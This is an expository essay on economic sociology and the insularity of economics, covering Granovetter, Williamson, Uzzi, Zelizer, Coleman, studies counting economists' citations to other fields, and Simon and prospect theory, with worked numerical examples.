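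Granovetter's main example was trust. Business people have many chances to cheat each other, and economists had two explanations for why they don't do it more often. One was that contracts and penalties deter cheating, and the other was that people share a general morality. Granovetter accepted that morality might explain why someone tips a waiter in a roadside restaurant they will never visit again. But when more money is at stake, people prefer to deal with someone they know, or someone a friend has dealt with. They have detailed information about that person, who also wants to keep their business. After a few years the two may be friends, and would be ashamed to cheat each other.

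He compared a fire in a theatre with a fire in a house. Strangers in a theatre may stampede, because walking calmly is foolish if everyone else runs. Families don't usually trample each other on the way out, because each member can count on the others not to.

Personal ties also make bigger crimes possible. An embezzler needs an employer's trust, and companies that rig bids need to trust each other. Diamond dealers seal valuable deals with a handshake, but Granovetter also describes a diamond company owner who faked invoices with the help of his accounting staff. When one of the staff talked to investigators, the owner had her murdered.

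This makes the theory realistic but harder to test, since close ties can explain both honesty and fraud. According to Richter's *New Economic Sociology and New Institutional Economics* (2001), the sociologists Victor Nee and Paul Ingram complained that one can't predict whether a personal tie will produce trust, and cited the old advice never to lend money to a friend.

### Why firms exist

Granovetter's main target was Oliver Williamson, an economist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize with Elinor Ostrom. Williamson built on Coase's idea of transaction costs to explain why companies do some things themselves and buy others from outside.

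Suppose a supplier spends $100,000 on a machine that makes parts for only one customer. The customer has promised $150,000 for the parts, which cost another $30,000 to make, so the supplier expects a profit of $20,000. But once the supplier has bought the machine, its scrap value is only $20,000. The customer can then find fault with the parts and offer $60,000 instead. The supplier would do better to accept, because making the parts brings in $30,000 after costs, while scrapping the machine brings in $20,000. Either way, the supplier loses at least $70,000.

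A supplier who expects this won't buy the machine. A contract may help, but no contract can cover everything that might go wrong. If the customer owned the supplier, a manager could settle a dispute by giving an order. Williamson therefore expected firms to take over work that requires this kind of specialised investment, especially if they need it often and can't predict what will happen. Firms can buy ordinary equipment on the market.

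Granovetter objected that Williamson underestimated the order between firms and overestimated the order inside them. He cited Robert Eccles's research on house-building in Massachusetts, where builders had many subcontractors to choose from but rarely used more than two or three in any trade. Builders and subcontractors had incentives to cheat each other, but builders prevented this by working with people they knew and didn't need to buy up the subcontractors.

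Granovetter cited Melville Dalton's study of a large chemical plant as evidence of disorder inside firms. The head office was supposed to count spare parts without warning, but somebody usually tipped off the managers. They hid parts in dirty basements and in departments that the counters had already visited. Dalton thought the managers cooperated better at this than they ever did on official business. Granovetter admitted that such detailed accounts were rare and that the plant might be exceptional.

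He did offer a different prediction, that firms would face more pressure to merge where their staff are strangers or don't get along. They would face less where stable relationships already keep order, even if the work needs specialised machines. He also complained that Williamson assumed efficient arrangements would survive without showing what eliminated the inefficient ones.

Williamson (1993), in *Opportunism and its Critics*, answered that he had never thought most people cheat most of the time, and that firms need safeguards because a few people do. His theory could also treat customs and social norms as background conditions that make some ways of organising business cheaper than others.

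He was more hostile to the word "trust". Coleman had defined it as a kind of bet. If *p* is the chance that the other person behaves well, *G* the gain if they do and *L* the loss if they don't, one should trust them when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

A manufacturer would gain $1,000 by sending cloth to a new workshop that turned out to be honest, and lose $3,000 if the workshop stole it. The manufacturer should send the cloth if the chance that the workshop is honest is above 75 percent. Williamson thought this was a sensible way to think about risk but objected to calling it trust, because "calculated trust is a contradiction in terms". He preferred to talk about commitments. In the machine example, the customer could pay $80,000 in advance. The supplier would then break even if the customer walked away, and could charge less because the deal was safer.

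The usual roles were reversed here, with the economist, Williamson, objecting to a sociologist's use of the word "trust" for a kind of calculation. Williamson had a point, because a deposit works even between people who dislike each other. But he didn't explain why builders who could demand deposits from anybody keep going back to the same few people. He could say that familiarity reduces transaction costs, but then his theory could be made to fit almost any friendship after the fact.

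Williamson also asked what the sociologists' richer account predicted that his didn't. Richter, who was on Williamson's side, reported that by 1995 a survey listed about a hundred references to empirical work supporting Williamson's theory. Williamson conceded that his theory dealt mainly with pairs of firms and that larger groups sometimes mattered. The argument about trust went on for a long time. *Trust, calculativeness, and relationships* (Möllering, 2014) introduced a special journal issue on it with an analysis of 432 articles.

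Williamson was an unusual imperialist. In *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), he advised economics students to "go native" when they studied organisation theory. He thought that ideas that looked silly to an economist often described real regularities in how organisations behave over time.

### Survival in the dress trade

Granovetter's article had no new data on whether personal ties help firms. Brian Uzzi, a sociologist at Northwestern University, collected some from New York's dress industry, where manufacturers send work to many small contractors. The contractors' workshops are cheap to start and easy to replace, so economists would expect personal ties to matter very little.

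Uzzi (1996) spent 117 hours interviewing 43 people at 23 firms for *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations*. The interviewees distinguished "market" relationships, in which people discussed only money, from "special" ones, in which they shared information about which styles were selling and fixed problems together. If a fabric turned out badly, for example, a manufacturer might make a short jacket instead of a long one and not bill the supplier.

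One manufacturer was moving all his production to Asia. He told his close contractors nine months ahead so that they could look for other work, but he told the others nothing. The warning was risky because it left the close contractors little reason to keep doing good work for him. In standard game theory, people who cooperate only for future business stop when they know it is about to end. One of the close contractors told Uzzi separately that he had kept up his quality in return for the warning. This is only one case, but it is hard to explain if both men were just protecting future profits.

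Uzzi then used records from the garment workers' union, which tracked who worked for whom in order to calculate dues. The records covered 484 contractors, 125 of which went out of business in 1991. He measured how concentrated each contractor's work was by squaring the share it did for each manufacturer and adding up the squares. A contractor that does 80 percent of its work for one manufacturer and 20 percent for another scores 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. One that divides its work equally among ten manufacturers scores 0.10. His interviewees had told him that concentrated work was a good sign of a special relationship.

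After adjusting for contractors' age, size, location and some other differences, Uzzi estimated that those with the most scattered work had a 27 percent chance of failing that year, compared with 14 percent for those with the most concentrated work.

He also found a point beyond which close ties did harm, but this applied to the ties of a contractor's partners. Contractors were least likely to fail when the manufacturers they worked for had a mixture of close and distant relationships with other contractors. He estimated that the best average score for these manufacturers was about 0.26, roughly what a manufacturer would get by dividing its work equally among four contractors. The odds of failure were about twice as high at the distant end of the range as at this score, and three times as high at the close end.

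Uzzi's explanation was that a closed circle of friends stops hearing about new ideas, and that obligations or grudges can override good business sense. One chief executive said that a close partner who felt cheated would "stay in business just long enough to get even". In a companion article, Uzzi (1997) added that firms with too many close ties are vulnerable to sudden shocks, such as a contractor's only customer moving to Asia.

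The benefit of a contractor's own close ties is better established than the harm from closed circles. Uzzi used one-sided statistical tests, which are easier to pass than the usual two-sided ones. Under two-sided tests, the benefit is still statistically significant in his full model, but both estimates of the harm miss the 5 percent threshold.

Cause and effect are also uncertain. Uzzi acknowledged that manufacturers may give steady work to contractors who were going to survive anyway. His data covered only unionised firms, for less than two years. The score measures how concentrated a contractor's orders are, and concentrated orders might help a small workshop even if its owner dislikes the customer. The interviews make his interpretation more plausible, but following the same firms for longer would have been a better test.

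### What people think money is for

Viviana Zelizer, a sociologist at Princeton, made a cultural version of the criticism. In a 1988 article she rejected economists' habit of leaving society out, and she also warned sociologists against reducing markets to networks of personal ties. She wanted to know what payments mean to the people who make them.

Zelizer's *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985) describes how Americans came to value children differently between the 1870s and the 1930s. In the 1870s, a mother who couldn't keep her baby might pay someone about $10 to take it away. Fifty years later, couples were paying $1,000 or more to adopt one. Over the same period, children mostly stopped earning wages for their parents. Becker's model explains how parents respond to the cost of a child, but it takes as given that they want children and why. Zelizer showed that their reasons had changed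 a great deal.

*The Social Meaning of Money* (1994) argues that people don't treat all dollars alike. They keep rent money and holiday money in separate jars, and they may feel uneasy about spending an inheritance on groceries. One example comes from a study of prostitutes in Oslo, who budgeted their welfare payments carefully for rent and bills but spent their earnings from prostitution quickly on drugs, alcohol and clothes.

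This suggests that British families may have spent more on children's clothes once mothers received the child benefit because of the benefit's name, or because mothers gained bargaining power, or both. To separate the two explanations, one has to compare money with different labels without changing who gets it. The economist Peter Kooreman did something close to this with Dutch data in 2000, and found that families spent much more of an extra guilder on children's clothes when it came from child benefit than when it came from other income. A later British study found that when child benefit rose unexpectedly, parents spent much of the increase on themselves, including on alcohol. So the label may affect spending in some cases, but it doesn't determine what people buy.

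Zelizer's *The Purchase of Intimacy* (2005) rejected both the idea that money always corrupts love and the idea that love is just another exchange. Couples, carers and relatives pay each other all the time, and they work hard to choose a form of payment that suits the relationship. A man can give his girlfriend a necklace but would insult her by giving her its price in cash. An economist could add a dislike of cash gifts to a model, but would have to learn from somebody like Zelizer which gifts cause offence and when.

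Her work is mostly historical and gives few predictions that can be tested with numbers, but it has had a lasting influence. *The Handbook of Economic Sociology*, edited by Neil Smelser and Richard Swedberg, lists culture and gender alongside networks as perspectives that have become central to the field, and cites her on this point.

### Coleman's scheme

Coleman thought sociologists should build on rational choice. He ran a seminar with Becker at Chicago and set out his theory in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). *From Market Catallactics To Universal Social Theory* (Zafirovski, 2001), a critical article, quotes Coleman's list of what he took from economics: starting from individuals, assuming that they maximise, and using the ideas of a social optimum and an equilibrium.

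Coleman wanted to explain how one social condition leads to another, such as how Protestantism might have led to capitalism, as Max Weber argued. He thought such an explanation had to pass through individuals. It should show how the social condition affects what people want, believe or can do, how they then choose, and how their choices combine into a new social outcome. Sociologists often draw this as a diagram shaped like a boat. Coleman thought Weber had explained how religious doctrine changed people's values and how those values changed their work, but complained that he had not explained how hard-working individuals together produce a capitalist economy.

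Granovetter's 1978 model shows why the last step matters. Imagine 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot if enough others have. The first will riot alone. The second will join if one person is rioting, the third if two are, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first person throws a stone, the second joins, then the third, until all 100 are rioting.

Now suppose the town puts up a camera, and only the second person minds it. This person now joins only if two others are already rioting. The first person throws a stone, and nobody follows. The camera made one person slightly less willing to riot, and that reduced the riot from 100 people to one. A survey of the crowd's attitudes would have found almost no difference between the two days.

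In this model, people weigh costs and benefits, as Coleman wanted, but they also watch each other, which was Granovetter's concern. The two approaches were closer than the quarrel about economics suggests. Coleman's most popular idea was probably "social capital", the resources people get from their relationships. One of his examples was the trust among New York's diamond merchants.

### Group loyalty and staying on at school

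Critics doubted that rational choice could be a theory of everything. Zafirovski quotes Smelser's complaint that rational choice "simultaneously explains everything and therefore nothing". The best rational choice sociologists avoided this problem by explaining specific phenomena.

In *Principles of Group Solidarity* (1987), Michael Hechter asked why some groups get so much from their members. Olson had explained why selfish people leave the work to others. Hechter argued that groups can overcome this when members depend on them for something they can't easily get elsewhere, and when the group can see who isn't contributing. One of his cases was the rotating credit association, in which ten people might each pay in $100 a month and take turns collecting the $1,000. Whoever collects first still owes $900 and could disappear, so these groups tend to form among people who know each other well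 and would find it hard to leave town. Hechter's argument is close to Granovetter's about trust, but Hechter also specified which ties should work.

The British sociologist John Goldthorpe was interested in why working-class children still left school earlier than middle-class children after education had become much cheaper. A common answer was that working-class families valued education less. In 1997 Goldthorpe and Richard Breen proposed that all families want the same thing, which is to stop their children from falling into a lower class than their parents. With invented chances:

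| After school | Professional job | Skilled manual job | Unskilled job |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Apprenticeship | 5% | 85% | 10% |

A doctor's child has a 60 percent chance of avoiding a fall below their parents' class by going to university and a 5 percent chance by taking an apprenticeship. For an electrician's child, the chances are 80 percent with university and 90 percent with an apprenticeship. The two make different choices, although they have the same goal and each path gives them the same odds of reaching any given class.

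Herman van de Werfhorst and Saskia Hofstede tested this on secondary school pupils in Amsterdam in 2007. Pupils who worried more about ending up below their parents had higher ambitions for their schooling, while their parents' interest in art and literature made no difference to these ambitions. But that interest helped explain how well pupils performed at school, and worry about ending up below their parents didn't. Goldthorpe's model and the cultural theory each explained a different part of the gap.

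### A minority in America, a school in Europe

Coleman founded the journal *Rationality and Society* in 1989 and became president of the American Sociological Association soon after, but rational choice never dominated American sociology as it had parts of political science. In 1994, the American sociologists James Baron and Michael Hannan reviewed the influence of economics on sociology for an economics journal. They found that sociologists had borrowed a lot from economics, sometimes only its vocabulary, and complained that sociologists had started to call almost every feature of social life a form of capital. Coleman died in 1995, and no other American of his standing replaced him as an advocate for rational choice.

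The approach did better in Europe, especially at Utrecht and Groningen in the Netherlands, at Mannheim in Germany and at Nuffield College, Oxford. European supporters were often less attached to the economists' version. Zafirovski reports that Goldthorpe saw a "whole family" of rational choice models that differed significantly from one another. The French sociologist Raymond Boudon treated weighing costs and benefits as a special case of acting for good reasons.

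Much of this work is now called analytical sociology. Its best-known theorist, Peter Hedström, explains people's behaviour by their desires, beliefs and opportunities, without assuming that they maximise anything. Analytical sociologists often use computer simulations to work out how individual choices combine. They have kept Coleman's scheme but relaxed his economic assumptions.

### Farrell's complaint

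The political scientist Henry Farrell complained about sociologists' criticism of rational choice in a blog post, Farrell (2009), *Economics as Sociology’s Other*. He wrote that "every second bloody article" he read by a sociologist seemed to include a section on the flaws of rational choice, though he admitted to some exaggeration. He said the sociologists always objected that economists assume people are isolated, with fixed desires and unlimited brainpower. He thought these objections hadn't advanced in thirty years and ignored any rational choice work that didn't fit the caricature. He suggested that senior sociologists agree on a "Standard Eight Point Critique" that everyone else could cite by number.

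Granovetter's article doesn't deserve this criticism. He called rational action "a good working hypothesis" and argued that behaviour that looks irrational often makes sense once one knows the person's situation. The managers who hid spare parts hurt the company but were sensibly looking after themselves. He also addressed a specific theory and said where his own predictions would differ. Uzzi went further by measuring ties and counting failures.

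Another sociologist, Neil Fligstein, tested Williamson's explanation of why large American companies had reorganised into separate divisions. Williamson thought that managers lost control as companies grew, and that divisions helped them regain it. Richter reports that Fligstein compared this theory with others, using lists of the 100 largest firms, and found that it explained little.

But Farrell was right about much of the rest. Richter reviewed seven sociologists' attacks on Williamson and found it peculiar that they kept targeting his 1975 book when he had spent the next twenty years revising his theory. Granovetter's own claims also became more sweeping. In *A Theoretical Agenda for Economic Sociology* (2000), he wrote that trust and power can make people act in ways that their incentives can't explain. This may be true, but it is harder to check than his earlier claim about which firms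 will merge.

Farrell suspected that sociologists repeated the objections to show which group they belonged to. He offered two articles as examples but no count, so this is a guess. Some authors may have included the paragraph because they expected a reviewer to ask for it. Farrell also blamed economists for doing sociology "often quite badly" without admitting that sociologists existed. He had once heard the economist Avner Greif tell a conference on institutional economics, to little enthusiasm, that game theory was really part of sociology and that everyone there should read Durkheim and Weber.

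## Is economics more closed than other social sciences?

Farrell complains that economists ignore sociologists. Researchers can partly check this by counting which disciplines scholars cite. A discipline is insular if its members mostly cite their own field. At least four teams have counted economists' citations since 2015, and their estimates of the share that go to other work in economics range from about 50 to more than 80 percent.

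### What to count

The usual measure is

insularity = references to the same field / all references

The share of a field's references that stay inside the field depends on which journals researchers include and how much weight they give each one. Suppose a field has one famous journal and nine ordinary ones, with 1,000 references each. In the famous journal, 80 percent of references stay inside the field, and in each of the others 50 percent do. The field's share is 53 percent if researchers pool all ten journals, 57.5 percent if they give the famous journal a quarter of the weight, and 80 percent if they include only the famous journal.

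The results also depend on which journals count as economics. An economist's citation of the *Journal of Finance* goes outside the field only if finance is classed as business studies. Most of these citation counts leave out books, which matter more in sociology and political science than in economics.

Citations are only a rough guide to how much one discipline learns from another, because scholars cite some work to attack it and use some ideas without citing anyone.

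### Ninety citations in ten years

*The Superiority of Economists* (2015), by two sociologists and an economist, Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, makes the best-known case against economics. It quotes 1997 figures based on the most cited journals in each field. Economists made 81 percent of their citations within their own field, compared with 59 percent for political scientists, 53 percent for anthropologists and 52 percent for sociologists.

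They also counted citations in each discipline's flagship journal between 2000 and 2009. The table gives the percentage of all references that went to the 25 top journals in each field. The rest went to books and other journals.

| Citing journal | To economics | To political science | To sociology |
|---|---|---|---|
| *American Economic Review* | 40.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| *American Political Science Review* | 4.1% | 17.5% | 1.0% |
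| *American Sociological Review* | 2.3% | 2.0% | 22% |

Over ten years, articles in the *American Economic Review* cited the leading sociology journals about 90 times, or roughly one citation for every ten papers. Articles in the *American Sociological Review* cited the leading economics journals about 550 times, or more than one citation per paper.

Sociologists and political scientists spread their citations over more journals and books, which lowers all the percentages in their rows. The gap is still large after allowing for this by comparing citations to another field's top journals with citations to one's own. For every 100 citations to the top economics journals, the economists made 2 to political science and fewer than 1 to sociology. For every 100 citations to their own top journals, the political scientists made 23 to economics and the sociologists made 10.

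Citation counts for individual scholars show the same pattern. Becker got 41 citations in the sociologists' flagship journal during the decade, and Williamson got 13. In the economists' journal, Granovetter and Max Weber got four each, and Pierre Bourdieu, the most cited name in American sociology, got one.

### A survey of 44 economists

Fourcade and colleagues also report a 2006 survey in which the sociologists Neil Gross and Solon Simmons asked American professors whether they agreed that "in general, interdisciplinary knowledge is better than knowledge obtained by a single discipline". Among economists, 57 percent disagreed, compared with 28 percent of political scientists, 25 percent of sociologists and 9 percent of psychologists.

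The survey approached only 100 people in each field, and 44 percent of the economists replied, so the 57 percent represents about 25 people. The 95 percent confidence interval for economists is roughly 43 to 72 percent, so we can't be sure that most economists held this view. The 32-point difference between economists and sociologists is too large to attribute to chance, though the people who replied may not have been typical.

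The question is also blunt. An economist who thinks interdisciplinary work is sometimes better and sometimes worse would have to disagree with the statement. Yet 87 percent of finance professors agreed with the statement, although financial economics dominates their field. If economists' methods alone made people dismissive of other disciplines, we would expect finance professors to be dismissive too.

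### Who reads economists

A group of economists replied in *Inside Job or Deep Impact?* (Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues, 2020). They found that other disciplines were citing economics more, and that economists were increasingly citing other social sciences. As their working paper explains (Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues, 2017), they picked a leading journal for each discipline, such as the *American Economic Review*, and added the journals it cited most. They weighted each journal by how often the leading one cited it, then followed citations between economics and 16 other disciplines from 1970 to 2015.

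Economics was the most cited social science in 7 of the 16 disciplines and about level with the leader in two more. Operations researchers, who study how to run things like warehouses and airlines efficiently, gave it about 13 percent of their citations, roughly twice the share in the late 1990s. Much of the growth came from citations to economists' empirical papers rather than their theory. Economics does well here on Lazear's market test of whether economists influence others.

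But a discipline can be widely cited by other fields and still cite them very little. Angrist and colleagues found that economists cited the other four social sciences in the study less than political scientists and sociologists did. About 2.5 percent of economists' weighted citations went to political science, and a little over 1 percent each to psychology and sociology. Angrist and colleagues conceded that economics had historically been the least outward-looking social science. But they concluded that it was "not uniquely or irredeemably insular", partly because economists had cited other social sciences more than psychologists had since about 1990.

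The comparison with psychology is rather flattering to economists because it misses many of psychologists' citations outside their field, which often go to medicine. In *The Interdisciplinarity of Economics*, Truc, Santerre and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the economists' results and noticed that the economists' list of about 75 medical journals included only one in psychiatry and two in neurology. When they counted every medical specialty, the share of psychologists' citations going to medicine, mathematics and similar fields rose to almost 20 percent.

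They also objected to the weights. The *American Economic Review* alone had 23 percent of the weight in economics, as much as the bottom 51 of the 69 journals combined. They then kept these weights but counted citations to every discipline, not just the chosen ones. In this count, economics was the only one of the five social sciences with less than 10 percent of its citations going to each of three groups: the other social sciences and humanities, business subjects, and the natural sciences and engineering.

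### An opening that missed the top journals

Truc and colleagues' own analysis covers 384 economics journals and thousands of other journals, going back to 1950. This table shows the percentage of references to work outside the citing discipline. The last column pools economics with psychology, management, political science, sociology and anthropology.

| Year | All economics journals | Five leading economics journals | Six disciplines together |
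|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 21% | 16% | 39% |
| 2000 | 25% | 18% | 41% |
| 2010 | 34% | 21% | 44% |
| 2018 | 46% | 21% | 47% |

Economists as a whole started citing other fields much more after the 1990s, but citation habits in the five leading journals barely changed. The gap between those journals and all of economics averaged 6 points from 1950 to 2000 and had reached 25 by 2018. Truc and colleagues add that in the other major social sciences, the most influential journals did contribute to the recent opening to other fields. The researchers still rank economics and management as the least outward-looking of the social sciences and humanities.

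This explains a good deal of the disagreement. In Truc and colleagues' data for 1997, the year of the 81 percent figure, 81 percent of citations in the five leading journals also went to economics, compared with 75 percent across all economics journals. Fourcade and colleagues were right that the share of outside citations in these five journals had been fairly stable since the Second World War, but by 2015 one could no longer generalise from them to the rest of economics.

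Sociology gained very little from the opening of economics to other fields. Between 2014 and 2018, about a third of economists' outside citations went to management, which in this classification includes most of finance. Environmental science also gained a lot, but sociology got less than 1 percent of all economists' references. The opening is still substantial if finance is counted as part of economics, because citations to the rest of management grew even faster.

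By contrast, the share of economists' references that went to mathematics fell from 15 percent in 1952 to 2 percent in 2019. In 1952, mathematics accounted for more than half of their references outside economics.

### Thirty-three journals at the centre

The most recent study, Baccini and Debernardi's *Self-Referentiality and Asymmetric Knowledge Flows Between Journals. The Case of Economics* (2026), has the widest coverage of economics. It analyses about 700 journals from EconLit, the American Economic Association's index of the field. It divides the journals into 34 groups, such as health economics and economic history, and compares three periods.

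| Period | References that stay within economics |
|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | 59.6% |
| 2012–2014 | 58.5% |
| 2019–2021 | 54.2% |

One group, which they call the core, did the opposite. It has 33 journals, including the five leading ones, every journal the American Economic Association publishes, and the top journals in labour, development and macroeconomics. More than 80 percent of the core's references are to work in economics, and that share has been rising. In a typical group, the share is half or less. The main finance journals also exceed 80 percent, though the paper is inconsistent about whether their share is rising or falling.

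Baccini and Debernardi suspect that much of the opening comes from the growth of applied fields, not from economists changing their habits. Suppose that 80 percent of references in core journals stay inside economics, compared with 45 percent in applied journals. If the core makes 40 percent of all references, the overall figure is 59 percent. If applied journals grow until the core makes only 25 percent, the figure falls to 54 percent, although every journal cites as it did before. The growth of applied fields can't be the whole explanation, because the share also fell within most groups.

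The exact percentages are less reliable than the trends, because they depend on which journals count as economics and on the database. EconLit includes journals of accounting, statistics and operations research, so an economist who cites an accountant is counted as citing economics. When Baccini and Debernardi used Truc and colleagues' narrower list, the share of citations within economics fell over time from 59 to 50 percent. With a broader classification, it fell from 74 to 71 percent. Truc and colleagues' own figure for 2007 was 68 percent, 9 points higher than Baccini and Debernardi's figure for 2006–2008, which used the same list but a different database.

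The core is also closed towards the rest of economics. To measure this, Baccini and Debernardi compared how much two groups of journals, *i* and *j*, rely on each other:

asymmetry = (references from *i* to *j* / all references from *i*) − (references from *j* to *i* / all references from *j*)

If 30 percent of labour economists' references go to the core, and 3 percent of the core's references go to them, the asymmetry is 27 points. Every other group relied on the core more than the core relied on it. Citations between specialist labour journals and the core were roughly balanced before the 2008 financial crisis, but by 2019–2021 the labour journals depended heavily on the core. Journals critical of mainstream economics also cite the core more than it cites them, perhaps because critics have to describe what they are criticising.

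So economics as a whole has become less closed, but its most prestigious part hasn't. Some of the new citations to other fields may not show that economists are learning from them. An economist who studies air pollution has to cite environmental scientists on where the smoke goes, but can do so without changing any assumption about how people behave. Baccini and Debernardi think the opening probably reflects both real exchange and economists applying their statistical methods to new subjects.

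### Does high standing close a discipline?

Fourcade and colleagues meant the title "The Superiority of Economists" in two senses. Economists have a superior position among social scientists, and many of them also feel superior. In 2012, economists teaching in American universities and colleges earned $103,000 on average, excluding consulting income, compared with $76,000 for sociologists. Business schools compete for them. In 2004, the top 20 American business schools had 549 teachers with economics doctorates, compared with 637 in the top 20 economics departments. Finance ministries, central banks and international organisations also employ many economists. In a survey from the early 2000s, 77 percent of graduate students in elite economics programmes agreed that economics was the most scientific social science.

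Economics is also more hierarchical internally. Between 2010 and 2014, 72 percent of the American Economic Association's elected council members came from the top five departments, compared with 20 percent for the sociologists' association and 12 percent for the political scientists'. People with doctorates from the top five economics departments made up 58 percent of authors in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, while people with doctorates from the top five sociology departments made up 35 percent of authors in the *American Journal of Sociology*.

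Fourcade and colleagues argue that this standing makes economists self-confident, which allows them to go on ignoring other fields. People at the edge of a hierarchy have to pay attention to those at the centre, who tend not to notice them.

An economist could reply that the field's standing comes from doing better work. On this view, other scholars cite economics because it is useful, and economists don't cite them back because they find their work less useful. The Harvard economist Richard Freeman wrote in 1999 that sociologists and political scientists "know less than we do, or so we believe".

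Another explanation for the lopsided citations, which doesn't depend on arrogance, is that economists agree with each other more than other social scientists do. A sociologist can find the standard economic view in a textbook, but an economist looking for the standard sociological view will find several and may stop looking. Backhouse and Fontaine (2018), in *Economics and Other Social Sciences*, point to specialisation instead. They write that from the late 1960s economists had less support and fewer opportunities for working with other social scientists, and that contact came to depend on individuals.

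Rising status does not seem to have closed economics. Economists' pay rose noticeably in the 1990s and 2000s, especially at the top, and economists as a whole began to cite other fields more then. Truc and colleagues find that the share of citations going to other fields in the five leading journals averaged 18 percent in the 1950s, 15 percent in the 1970s and 21 percent in the 2010s. Specialisation fits the 1970s dip somewhat better than status does. Across all economics journals, the share also fell, from an average of 24 percent in the 1960s to 20 percent in the 1970s.

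The most prestigious economics journals are also the most closed, which gives more support to Fourcade and colleagues. But prestigious journals in other social sciences also became more open. Economics may differ in how tightly a few people control its top journals. In *Exploring the Shape of Economics*, Baccini, Barabesi and Debernardi (2025) linked journals that shared editors, authors, references or subject matter, and concluded that shared editors did the most to shape the hierarchy. Young economists need to publish in these journals to get good jobs, so they have a reason to cite what the editors value. But editors may sit on the same boards because they already agree about what good economics is.

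Baccini and Debernardi interpret the core's increasing closure after 2008 as a defence against outside criticism. This is hard to establish from three periods. The crisis embarrassed economists, who had mostly failed to predict it, but Fourcade and colleagues think it also increased demand for their advice, so it isn't clear that their standing fell.

Economists' success and standing probably reinforce each other. They offered governments, companies and other scholars something they wanted, and the resulting attention made it easy for economists to ignore other fields. A sociologist who writes about markets without mentioning economists can expect a reviewer to object, while an economist can usually publish work on families in a top journal without mentioning sociologists.

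A better test would compare countries where economists have different standing. The French economist Thomas Piketty has suggested that economists in France have to set aside their contempt for other disciplines because economists aren't very respected there. But when the sociologist Olivier Godechot studied economists at a Paris school for the social sciences, he found that they stuck together and kept outsiders at a distance, much as economists in America do.

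## What did economics take from psychology?

Economists rarely cite psychologists, yet two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, wrote what has become the most cited paper in economics. They published *Prospect Theory* (1979) in *Econometrica*, one of the five leading economics journals. It describes how people choose between gambles, and it contradicts the theory economists normally used. Herbert Simon had attacked the same theory more than twenty years earlier, but economists had largely ignored him.

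### Simon's house seller

Simon, who had trained as a political scientist, argued in 1955 that people can't do the calculations economists' models require. They have limited information, time and brainpower, which he called "bounded rationality". They "satisfice", which means they search until they find an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

Suppose someone is selling a house. Each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $200,000 and $400,000, and waiting for an offer costs $4,000. The seller takes the first offer above some target.

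| Target | Average number of offers | Average price | Left after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 2 | $350,000 | $342,000 |
| $350,000 | 4 | $375,000 | $359,000 |
| $360,000 | 5 | $380,000 | $360,000 |
| $390,000 | 20 | $395,000 | $315,000 |

The best target is $360,000, but the seller has to know the range of offers and the cost of waiting to work that out. A seller who simply decides that $350,000 would be nice does almost as well. If good offers don't come, the seller can lower the target.

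Economists could readily answer Simon by treating search as one more cost and still assuming that people maximise, as Stigler did for shoppers in 1961. This doesn't fully answer him, because someone who can't work out the best choice is unlikely to be able to work out the best amount of searching. But Simon's theory is incomplete too. Unless it explains where the target comes from, we can't use it to predict whether the seller will end up with $359,000 or $315,000.

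Economists honoured Simon more than they used his work. He won the Nobel prize in 1978, and *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* (Svorenčík and Truc, 2022) reports that economists cited him often, but mostly for the 1955 article, which was closest to their own mathematics. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought the lack of a formal approach had held the subject back. Simon also rejected rational choice theory outright when economists were very confident in it. He then moved towards cognitive science and artificial intelligence and left no stable group of economists to continue his work. Oliver Williamson was an exception, since his theory of the firm relies on bounded rationality.

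George Katona, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, had much the same experience. He was using the term "behavioral economics" by 1947 and surveyed consumers about their plans and expectations. The economist James Tobin said that Katona's disdain for maximising models had put economists off.

### A coin toss for $150

Kahneman and Tversky challenged expected utility theory, which Becker used to model criminals' choices. Economists usually apply the theory to the total wealth a person would have after each outcome.

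In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. Someone whose savings have just fallen from $60,000 to $50,000 is unhappier than someone whose savings have just risen from $40,000 to $50,000, although both now have the same amount. People also give losses more weight than gains of the same size (loss aversion), and they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

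Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on all this. The value of a gain or loss *x* is

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain

*v*(*x*) = −*λ* × (−*x*)^0.88 for a loss, with *λ* = 2.25

so a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The exponent of 0.88 means that each extra dollar matters slightly less than the one before. A probability *p* gets the weight

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* / (*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)^(1/*γ*)

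where *γ* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1 percent chance of winning then counts as about 5.5 percent, and a 99 percent chance counts as about 91 percent.

The table compares the two theories for a person with $50,000 who is offered a coin toss that pays $150 for heads and costs $100 for tails. It uses the logarithm of wealth as the utility.

| | Expected utility | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
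| Value of heads | 10.8228 | 82.2 |
| Weight on heads | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Value of tails | 10.8178 | −129.5 |
| Weight on tails | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Total | 10.8203 | −24.2 |
| Value of refusing | 10.8198 | 0 |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse |

Under expected utility, the bet is as good as a gift of nearly $25. With this utility function, only someone with less than $300 in total wealth would turn it down. Under prospect theory, the person refuses the bet, as many people do.

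The numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure amounts on a computer for a flat fee of $25. The typical student would risk losing $100 on a coin flip only if the possible win was at least $202. The formulas above give about $274 instead, so they only approximate even these students' choices.

The theory also explains why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets. The students valued a 1 percent chance of winning $200 at $10, although it is worth $2 on average. They thought a 1 percent chance of losing $200 was as bad as losing $3 for certain, so they would have paid more than the average loss of $2 for insurance. When the chances were even, they instead played safe with gains and gambled to avoid losses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full pattern.

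### Why economists listened this time

Prospect theory was easy for economists to use. People in the theory still maximise something, and an economist could put the new formulas into an old model and see what changed. Kahneman and Tversky also kept expected utility as the standard for how people ought to choose. Simon had wanted economists to study how people actually make decisions, which would have required them to learn new research methods.

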